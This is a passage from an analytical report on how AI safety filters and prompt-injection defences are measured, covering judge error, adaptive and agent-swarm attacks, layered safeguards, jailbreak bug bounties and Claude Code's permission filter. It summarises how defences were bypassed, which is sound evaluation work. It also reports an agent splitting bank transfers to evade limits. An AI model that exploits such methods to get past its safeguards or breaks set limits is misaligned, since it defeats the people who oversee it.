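Even a well-defined rate can be invalid if the prompts don't test what they are meant to test. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, ten in each of 16 categories. In some categories, between 80% and 94% of the requests succeeded without a jailbreak. But not all of the requests were harmful. Those under "Adult Content" included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers, and answering either would not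 violate the policies on any reasonable reading. Among the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly fine.

Bad labels can also make a good filter look weak. If a fifth of the prompts labeled harmful in a test are actually harmless, a perfect filter would have a block rate of 80%. A filter with a block rate of 100% would be wrongly blocking the harmless prompts, but a buyer who compared only the two rates would choose the worse filter.

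### Mistakes by the judge

The judge is another source of error. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

This has the same form as the formula for a block count, with the judge in place of the filter.

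Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally safe systems, each with a true attack success rate (ASR) of α = 0.5, and a judge that grades 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, the expected ASR is 0.46. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second system, its expected ASR is 0.60. A judge that is equally accurate on both systems can therefore make one look 14 percentage points worse, because it undercounts successes against the first and overcounts them against the second.

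A judge's accuracy can vary by model and by attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that their judges often scored one type of safe response from Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Attacks that add gibberish to a request may look stronger than they are, because a confused model can produce nonsense that a judge takes for a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's scores against a careful reading of the responses, separately for each system and each attack.

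These errors matter more as systems get safer. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. If half of all attacks succeed, the expected ASR is 47.5%, close to the true 50%. If only 1% succeed, the expected ASR is about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the recorded successes are the judge's mistakes. A score as low as 1.4% could come entirely from a judge that misgrades one safe answer in 70, even if the model never failed.

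A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

But this requires people to grade a sample of the answers, and the sample must be large when the false positive rate is small. It also assumes that the graders agree on what counts as harmful.

### Ten filters on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available filters on 1,445 prompts. Young took 1,300 from published collections and wrote the other 145 for the study. Many of the new prompts present a request as ordinary business or research. The best filter overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on the published prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

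Those percentages measure accuracy, so they depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which differs greatly between the two sets. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A filter that never blocked anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, an apparent fall of 31 points, even though it treats every prompt the same way.

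Young also reports each filter's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which is enough to calculate recall on each of the two sets. The results for the ten harmless new prompts are the only unknown, so the calculation gives a narrow range. The table counts only the harmful prompts that a filter explicitly flagged.

| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
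|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard did much worse on the new prompts, catching about a third of the harmful ones, compared with nine in ten from the public collections. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts. Young's conclusion that all the filters did substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too strong.

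Young singles out IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the filter that generalised best. It flagged only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and classified only 66% of harmless prompts correctly. By Young's count, it let through 12.5% of harmful prompts, which leaves about 38% on which it gave no usable verdict. In 11% of responses it answered the prompt as a chatbot would, sometimes with the harmful material it was supposed to stop. Its recall on harmful prompts could be 50% or 87.5%, depending on whether an operator allows or blocks prompts that get no usable verdict.

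Young suspects *contamination* in Qwen3Guard's case. Public test prompts may have been in the filter's training data, so it may recognise those prompts without having learned to recognise harm in general. Young accepts that the study can't prove this, and there are other good explanations.

The new prompts may be harder, or less harmful. In one of Young's examples, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. In another, the user asks what protects an organisation against social engineering, meaning tricks that get staff to give away access. That question could come from a staff training course, and a filter might well have been right to let it through. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but they could all have been too strict. Young also chose styles of attack that seemed likely to work. The small size of the new set matters less,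 because its margin of error is about 8 points and Qwen3Guard's recall fell by more than 50 points.

Young's results for the public prompts also count against contamination as a general explanation. The filters' average error rate was 57% on jailbreaks posted online in 2022 and 2023 and 55% on another public collection of jailbreaks, but between 9% and 28%, depending on the category, on the plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench. All of these prompts were public, so publication alone can't make a prompt easy, and the form of the request clearly matters a great deal.

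But Qwen3Guard, the filter with the largest fall, caught most of the public jailbreaks, so this doesn't settle the question for it. It may have trained on those prompts, or it may have learned to recognise the usual styles of jailbreak but not a harmful request in a businesslike tone. The difference matters to someone trying to improve the filter. It matters little to someone deciding whether to buy it, because in both cases 91% overstates how well it would do against attackers who write differently.

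A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Testers could write new requests in the old style, where a fall in recall would suggest memorisation. They could also rewrite old requests in a new style, where a fall would suggest that the style was responsible. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, rewriting harmful tasks from AILuminate, an established industry benchmark, in forms borrowed from the humanities while keeping their aim. If the rewriting preserves the aim, the new versions are still harmful.

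Some testers avoid contamination by keeping their prompts secret. Gray Swan doesn't publish its test items, and Artificial Analysis raised the share of private data from 25% to 45% in the index that no longer includes WildGuardTest. But outsiders can't check secret prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues discovered the questions about dating apps only because Chu and colleagues had published their prompts.

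### What the filter stops and what the model would do anyway

A block rate on a fixed test can also mislead because the filter doesn't work alone. In *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) put several filters in front of Llama 3 8B and attacked it in nine ways. For each filter, they reported how many attacks got past it and how many drew a harmful answer from the whole system.

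Without any filter, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. When Llama Guard checked the requests, it stopped 29.6% of the attacks, but the success rate fell only to 22.7%. The model would have refused most of the requests that the filter stopped, and many of the attacks that worked on the model also got past the filter. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the filter blocks about 30% of attacks, even though installing it lowers the success rate by only about one percentage point. Another filter, WildGuard, stopped 64.8% of attacks and cut the success rate to 14.3%.

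Even the 23.7% depends on how Wang, Ji and colleagues averaged their results. They gave each of the nine attacks equal weight. One attack, which works through a long conversation, succeeded 91% of the time and accounts for over two-fifths of the average. Weighting the attacks by the number of prompts in each would lower the figure to about 16%. Both weightings are valid, but they represent different populations of attackers, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to state how common they assume each goal to be.

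With agents, nearly all of the safety may come from the filter rather than the model. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two open models on transferring money in a simulated bank. The rules banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting a payment to get around the limit. Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules when it could only write text, but it often broke them when it could make transfers, even though nobody had tried to trick it.

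In one setting of the experiment, the bank's software blocked forbidden transfers, and in the other it recorded them and let them go through. On tasks that required some arithmetic before the payment, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases with blocking on and completed one in 41% of cases with blocking off.

The gap seems to come from the model behaving differently in the two settings. In one example, it tried to send $2,000 in a single payment when blocking was on, and split the same sum into two payments when blocking was off. Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as violations that the blocking suppressed. That doesn't follow, because the 41% comes from the setting without blocking. With blocking on, the software was supposed to catch every forbidden transfer, so the number completed there should be zero. It is unclear why the model would break the rules half as often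 when nothing stopped it.

The 82% is still worth knowing because it measures how often the model attempts a forbidden transfer. With blocking on, a record of completed transfers would show zero violations, just as it would for a model that always obeyed the rules. But if the filter missed 5% of forbidden transfers, a model that attempted one in 82% of tasks would complete one in about 4% of tasks, compared with 0.05% for a model that attempted one in 1% of tasks. In this case the block count is useful as a warning about the model, even though it looks like evidence that the filter works well.

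These figures come from a single task and from models that are now old. Yu and colleagues designed the scenarios as stress tests and expect violations to be rarer in ordinary use.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis launched an index that ranks models on safety. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes it as measuring how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

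The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm and child abuse. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context. Leaving them out should reduce disputes about which prompts are harmful, but it also means that a high score is no evidence of safety in those areas.

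Each model's score is a weighted average of its refusal rate on harmful requests and its answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Counting both prevents a model from winning by refusing everything, but very different models can get the same score. If refusals had two-thirds of the weight, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, and so would a model that refused 89% and answered 90%. The second would fail to refuse eleven times as many harmful requests. Anyone who mainly cares about misuse should look at the refusal rate separately.

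The index tests closed models through their developers' interfaces, and open models on local machines with no safety filters. For a closed model, an apparent refusal may come from the model or from a filter in the developer's interface. Artificial Analysis separates the two when it analyzes how models refused. The distinction matters to a business that plans to use the same model through another company's platform, because the model's own refusals would carry over but the developer's filter might not.

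Artificial Analysis wants its index to simulate what a motivated person would face. Such a person can download an open model and run it without filters, so it is fair to compare a closed model with its filters to an open one without them. That comparison would not show which developer had better trained its model to refuse.

Testing an open model alone wouldn't show how safe it is when a company deploys it with a filter. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which publishes grades from the AILuminate tests, rates Ministral 8B and Mistral Large "Fair" when tested alone. With a filter on their outputs, both get "Good".

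### What 91% compliance means

The policy behind a compliance percentage may require more than a refusal. When a user seems suicidal, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to respond with care and direct the person to help such as a crisis line, so blocking the conversation could be a failure.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's policy in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

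heise's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on the announcement, assumed 800 million weekly users and arrived at 1.2 million conversations a week about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's estimate was a share of users, so the result should be 1.2 million people, each of whom may have had several such conversations. Multiplying that by the 9% failure rate on test responses gives about 108,000, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how many people in crisis ChatGPT fails every week.

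The calculation doesn't work, mainly because OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. It wanted a test hard enough to leave room for improvement, and it warns that the error rates are not representative of normal traffic.

The share of real responses that comply is therefore probably higher than 91%, but OpenAI didn't publish it. It reported only that non-compliant responses about self-harm and suicide had fallen by an estimated 65% in real use. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

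The units also differ, since the 91% is a share of test conversations and the 0.15% is a share of people. Suppose 99% of real responses comply and each of the 1.2 million people gets ten relevant responses a week. If failures are independent, about 115,000 people would get at least one non-compliant response each week, which is more than the naive calculation gives. If 99.9% comply, the number is about 12,000, and we can't determine from the test result which compliance rate is closer to the real one.

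OpenAI reported results from both its tests and real use for three topics, so readers can check whether progress on the tests carries over to real use. The percentages in the third column show the fall in non-compliance as a share of its earlier level.

| Topic | Compliance on the test, before and after | Fall in non-compliance on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
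| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% |

For self-harm and suicide, the fall on the test was close to the fall in real use, although the latter also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced at the time. For the other two topics, test results improved considerably more than results in real use, possibly because OpenAI trained the model using the same detailed guides to good and bad responses that it used for grading. Still, all three topics improved on both measures, which is decent evidence that the tests reflect the model's behavior in real use to some extent.

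The 91% also calls for some caution because an automated grader produced it. When OpenAI asked clinicians to grade responses, any two of them agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so the score depends partly on whose standard the grader applies. Clinicians also found 52% fewer undesired responses about self-harm and suicide from the new model than from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is an older model, so their figure doesn't confirm the rise from 77% to 91%.

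The 0.15% is also uncertain. As with Facebook's prevalence estimates, a few false alarms can inflate a figure this small, and wrongly flagging one user in 2,000 would account for a third of it. The detector will also miss people who hide their distress or express it indirectly, and the estimate for real use would leave out responses to them.

In a 2026 update, OpenAI described "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT use earlier context to recognise patterns of harmful intent, including patterns spread over several conversations. A test made up of separate conversations can't measure how well these summaries work across conversations. Testers would need sets of linked conversations in which no single conversation reveals the user's intentions.

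## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the filter

A fixed test set shows how a filter handles attacks people wrote earlier, often against some other system. A real attacker can see what the filter blocks and try something else. If a test allows this, the result depends on the attacker's skill and number of tries as well as on the filter. The same filter can block almost everything one attacker tries and almost nothing from another, so a block rate means little without a description of who was attacking and how hard they tried.

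### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The researchers tested eight of the defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against AI agents that do office and travel tasks. They compared the benchmark's fixed attack with an automated search that could query the system up to 800 times per scenario and learn from the responses. The table shows some results for two models. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and the four products below it are filters.

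| Model | Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
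| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |

The paper's most striking contrast concerns Spotlighting and a similar defence, Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from a model that its developers had specially trained to resist prompt injection, and the search reached 99% on that model. But with GPT-5 Mini, the search reached only 47% against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. The search succeeded more often than fixed attacks on every model in the study, but the gap varied a lot.

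The GPT-5 Mini results also show how little a fixed attack may reveal. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, so a vendor could have put a useless filter in front of it and truthfully reported that every attack in the test failed.

PIGuard resisted the attacks better than the other filters, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. The filters did slow the attacks. The median number of queries before a first success rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard, excluding scenarios in which the search never succeeded. The search had access to each filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually doesn't, and this made the test harsher.

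Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one participant succeeded on each. This compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on about 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

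The competition's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. On five of the six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard installed than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks things seems unlikely to help attackers that much. The scoring rewarded short prompts, so contestants who had already succeeded had a reason to submit shorter versions, each of which could count as another success. A rate per submission in an open competition may therefore reflect the contestants' goals more than the filter's quality.

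### The same model against a stronger attacker

By autumn 2026, defenders appeared to be doing much better. Attacks collected from a large public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether the success rate was low because the models had become robust or because the attacks were outdated.

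They wrote 100 new scenarios in which the attacker tries to make the agent do something harmless but unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood-pressure reading. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could each make 20 attempts per scenario, or 320 in total. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model under attack resisted every attempt.

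| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

Argon, the most robust model in the study, scored 100%, 87% or 66%, depending on the attacker and the budget. A tester would have judged Gemini 3.8 Flash fairly secure using the weaker attacker and very insecure using the stronger one.

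The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every query has the same independent chance of success, so a model that resisted 87% of attacks at 150 queries should resist about 74% at 320. Argon resisted 66%, which means the formula predicted too few successful attacks, whereas it had predicted too many for Claude Opus 4.5. The likely reason for the difference is that Kurakin and colleagues' attackers learn from one another as they go, which can outweigh the usual slowdown in successes once only hard cases remain. With 100 scenarios, chance could also explain some of the eight-point gap.

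A resistance figure can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The researchers suggest that models that are better at hacking in general also tend to be better at prompt injection. Their evidence depends heavily on Argon, which did by far the best at both. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3.8 Flash on a hacking benchmark but was barely better at attacking Argon.

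These tests measured the models' own resistance, because the researchers had switched off Google's safety classifiers and its separate defences against prompt injection. The attacks also had harmless goals, so the results may not apply to harmful ones. A model might follow an instruction to log a blood-pressure reading and still refuse to delete someone's files.

In one smaller experiment, the researchers left the standard defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An existing open-source attack succeeded in 2 of them, and a version of the new attack succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. In different tests in the paper, the same model resisted 97.5%, 92.5%, 3% and 1% of attacks. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the defences, because the scenarios, attackers and budgets also changed.

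### Reporting success against effort

A curve of attack success rate against attacker effort is more useful here than a single rate. Suppose attackers get past filter A for 1% of their goals with one try per goal and for 60% with 300 tries, while for filter B the figures are 4% and 20%. Filter A would look better in a table of single-try results, and it may be the right choice for a company that closes accounts after a few blocks and can keep people from coming back. A company that expects persistent attackers with many accounts should prefer B.

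The curve would also need a description of the attacker, including what it could see, because a tester who withholds information from the attacker will get a flatter curve. Nasr and colleagues let their search use the filters' confidence scores. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon's resistance to a weaker attacker dropped from 100% to 92% when that attacker could read Argon's reasoning.

Even a flat curve may rise if the test runs longer. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on a chatbot whose instructions contained three secrets, including a database access code. An AI attacker tried to extract them in rounds of ten attempts, adapting after each round. For most of the defences, almost nothing leaked for many rounds, and then the chatbot suddenly revealed most or all of the secrets. This happened after 39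 rounds for a defence that screened requests, and after 277 rounds for one that put security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions.

In a separate test of 25 rounds (250 attacks), the defence that later lasted 277 rounds had one minor leak, a rate of 0.4%. A tester who stopped there would probably have called it secure. The order in which the defences failed may be partly luck, since a second campaign against the same defence could have broken through much earlier or later. Even so, the failures were sudden, so it is risky to assume that a flat curve would stay flat beyond the amount of testing done.

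The number of queries is also an awkward way to compare the effort of human and automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that an automated attack may need far more queries than a person and still finish sooner. Testers could report money or working hours as well, so that the curve better reflects the money and time an attacker needs.

### What a second filter adds

If one filter misses 20% of attacks and another misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 2% get past both. This is correct only if the filters' mistakes are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, start from the general formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each filter, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

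p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the share that would get past both filters if they were independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the filters miss together than that. In the example, the square root is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.12. If ρ is 0.5, the share that gets past both filters is 2% + 0.5 × 12%, or 8%. The better filter alone would have missed 10%, so adding the other one lowers the share by only two percentage points.

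The formula applies when both filters judge the same prompts, but an adaptive attacker writes a different prompt for each filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | What the tester does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior-level co-vulnerability | Attacks each filter separately, with prompts adapted to it | Whether the same harmful requests can get past both filters |
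| Prompt-level co-failure | Sends the same prompts to both filters | Whether both filters miss the same text, as in the formula |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attacks all the filters together | How often an attacker gets past the complete system |

The first two can give opposite answers. An attacker might get the same 50 harmful requests past either filter, even though each filter catches every prompt written for the other. The requests would then overlap completely, but none of those prompts would get past both filters.

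Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They used 100 harmful requests and repeated each adaptive attack three times. Without a safeguard, the attack success rate was 0.74. The only safeguard that made a big difference was a *guard model*, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers, which cut the rate to 0.03.

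They then tried a second kind of attack, which used about a thirtieth as many attempts per request. It was much weaker in general, succeeding only 22% of the time on the unprotected model, but it still succeeded 19% of the time with the guard model in place. The guard model seemed to stop nearly all of the first attack but hardly any of the second. A company that had run only the first test would have installed this filter expecting about 3% of attacks to succeed, when an attack that needed far fewer attempts could succeed six times as often.

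The block rates varied just as much. One filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, at the same setting blocked 100% of one class of attack prompts and 0% of another.

A safeguard could also block many attacks yet add almost no protection, as Wang, Ji and colleagues had found with fixed attacks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their work on Llama 2 7B, one safeguard blocked 64% of 800 attack prompts but barely changed attack success, because the model would have resisted nearly all of the blocked prompts anyway. Another safeguard blocked only 37% but stopped many more prompts that would have worked.

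To find out whether pairs of safeguards had the same weaknesses, Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran the same attack repeatedly on unprotected Vicuna. The sets of requests that succeeded in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. For pairs of safeguards other than the guard model, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.65. These safeguards tended to fail on the same requests about as much as two runs of the attack succeeded on the same requests with no safeguard. Most of the overlap arose because some requests were easier than others to get the model to answer.

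A high ρ may arise because two filters have the same blind spot, or just because some of the test requests are easy. In either case, the filters protect less together than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

Attacks succeeded more often against the combined safeguards than the separate tests predicted. Against six safeguards without the guard model, attacks succeeded 57% of the time. The researchers had expected 47%, based on which requests got past every safeguard separately. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time against the best of the six alone, so the other five helped somewhat. None of the four pairs that the researchers tested did better than its stronger member alone.

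All seven defenses together reduced attack success to 0.02, hard to distinguish from the 0.03 achieved by the guard model alone. But the combination refused 83% of the harmless requests in one test set, compared with 26% for the guard model and 8% for unprotected Vicuna. In another set, it refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts.

Both models are small and were already old when the study came out, and the tests covered only single messages. Modern systems may combine filters that work much better together. But the distinction between the three quantities doesn't depend on the model, and a company that has tested its filters only one at a time doesn't know how well its complete system works.

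### Filters that held up

One of the defences Deep and colleagues tested was an output filter, a short piece of ordinary code that withholds any answer containing text from the chatbot's instructions. They report zero leaks in 15,000 attacks. The total is a little unclear, because they describe three runs of 5,000 attacks with this filter alone and three more with all the defences combined, but none of the six runs produced a leak.

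This filter might work better than the others because it looks for a short list of exact strings, and an attacker's arguments can't change the result of a string comparison. That approach wouldn't work for harm, because nobody can list every harmful answer in advance. A filter for harm has to classify answers by meaning, usually with a language model, so attackers can search for wording that it misclassifies.

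The score of zero shows that the filter reliably stops exact copies of the secrets, but it can't rule out leaks in other forms. The researchers detected leaks by looking for exact strings, as the filter did. If an answer revealed a secret without quoting it exactly, it could get past the filter and the judge would record no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The number of attacks also overstates the amount of evidence. By the rule of three, 15,000 clean trials would put the failure rate below 0.02%, but by Kaur's argument about adaptive testing, each run is closer to one long trial. Six clean runs can't rule out that a run would succeed as often as 39% of the time. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its tools. The results may still be right, but a test by someone else with an independent judge would be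 more convincing.

Their simplest recommendation is that developers keep secrets out of the model's instructions, so that no prompt can extract them. Some agents get similar protection by committing to a plan before they read any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their main tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The drawback is that many useful tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads.

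A filter that has to judge meaning also did well in an adaptive test. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary language model to find planted instructions and remove them before the agent saw the text. They ran an automated attacker once against unprotected agents and once against agents with the filter, and kept its five best attack templates from each run.

| Attacks developed against | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
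|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agents | 70.48% | 0.00% |
| Agents with PromptArmor | 36.99% | 0.34% |

Adapting to the filter hardly helped the attacker. The templates developed against PromptArmor were also only about half as effective on unprotected agents, which may mean attackers have to lose some effectiveness to get past the filter. The filter wrongly flagged 0.7% of clean material in this test, so it didn't achieve its result by blocking everything.

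This is good evidence that a filter can withstand some adaptation. But Shi and colleagues tested their own filter with one kind of attacker and five templates, a much weaker test than 800 queries tailored to each scenario. They also tested a filter from Protect AI with fixed attacks, which succeeded 19% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a Protect AI filter with their adaptive search, using other models, they succeeded 81% to 94% of the time. PromptArmor's 0.34% is far lower than 19%, but it could still rise a lot under a stronger attack.

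### Hours to a bypass

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how much expert time an attack takes. Its red team looks for a *universal jailbreak*, a general method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the red team, the time rose from about 10 minutes to about 7 hours.

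This is some of the best evidence that safeguards can improve. The talk attributes the gains to companies' investment in protection, including separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable.

Seven hours is also less than a day's work for an expert. It might discourage someone who is merely curious, but it wouldn't stop an organised group. Protection also varies by type of harm. On one model, AISI needed about 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A company could accurately quote the first figure for biology while its filters offered very little protection against other harms.

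The more recent *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026 published in The Star, reports that AISI's red team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to provide hacking tips in about six hours. This doesn't show that progress had stopped at six or seven hours, because the models, subjects and definitions of success may have differed between tests.

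Times like these can also vary greatly by chance. If the chance of finding a bypass is the same in every hour, a single search that takes seven hours is consistent with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. If two times each came from one search, even a 40-fold difference between them would be barely enough to show that the averages differ. Experienced testers are probably more consistent than this model assumes, but a published time should still come with the number of searches it is based on.

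The time also covers only the first success. If an expert takes seven hours to find a general method and then shares it, the next thousand people may need only minutes. How long the method keeps working and whether attackers can move to another service matter as much as how long the method took to find. Automation could also shorten the initial search. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a time based on human work may not stay accurate for long.

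Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, are another way to measure attackers' effort. Anthropic used them to test its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that produced detailed answers to all ten.

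If discoveries come at a steady rate, finding none in 3,000 hours suggests that people like these would need at least 1,000 hours on average to find one. That is far longer than AISI's seven hours, but the comparison isn't fair because the participants averaged only about 16 hours each, and 183 people working mostly alone may achieve less than one skilled team that spends 3,000 hours building on its own findings.

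HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a later public challenge that opened a demonstration version of the classifiers to outside researchers in February 2025. At least one participant found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic describes this as blocking 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have worked (the 81.6-point drop divided by the original 86). The percentage applies to the particular attacks in that test, while the bounty gives a rough idea of how much work a new attack would take. A buyer would want both, since neither can be calculated from the other.

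According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), a further invitation-only round ended in May 2025 and its participants moved directly to another programme for the classifiers. A continuing bounty could produce the kind of curve that one-off tests lack, if the company published the hours spent and the bypasses found in each period. The hours would matter most when no bypasses were reported, because that might mean either that the filter had improved or that people had stopped looking.

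## One permission filter, measured in several ways

Auto mode, which filters the actions of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, has an unusually long public record. Its published miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%, and in one test no attack succeeded. The differences matter to many people because new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

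Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a language model makes that decision, though Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions never reach it. The agent can always read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review those edits later. Every other action goes through a quick check that errs towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the quick one flags. Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision.

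Most of the measurements below come from Anthropic, firms it hired or one of its customers. The April figures come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the September figures come from *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

| Published in 2026 | Test set or sample | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed (95% interval roughly 9% to 30%) |
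| March | Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| March | Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% false blocks |
| April | Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 253 | 81% of unauthorised actions missed |
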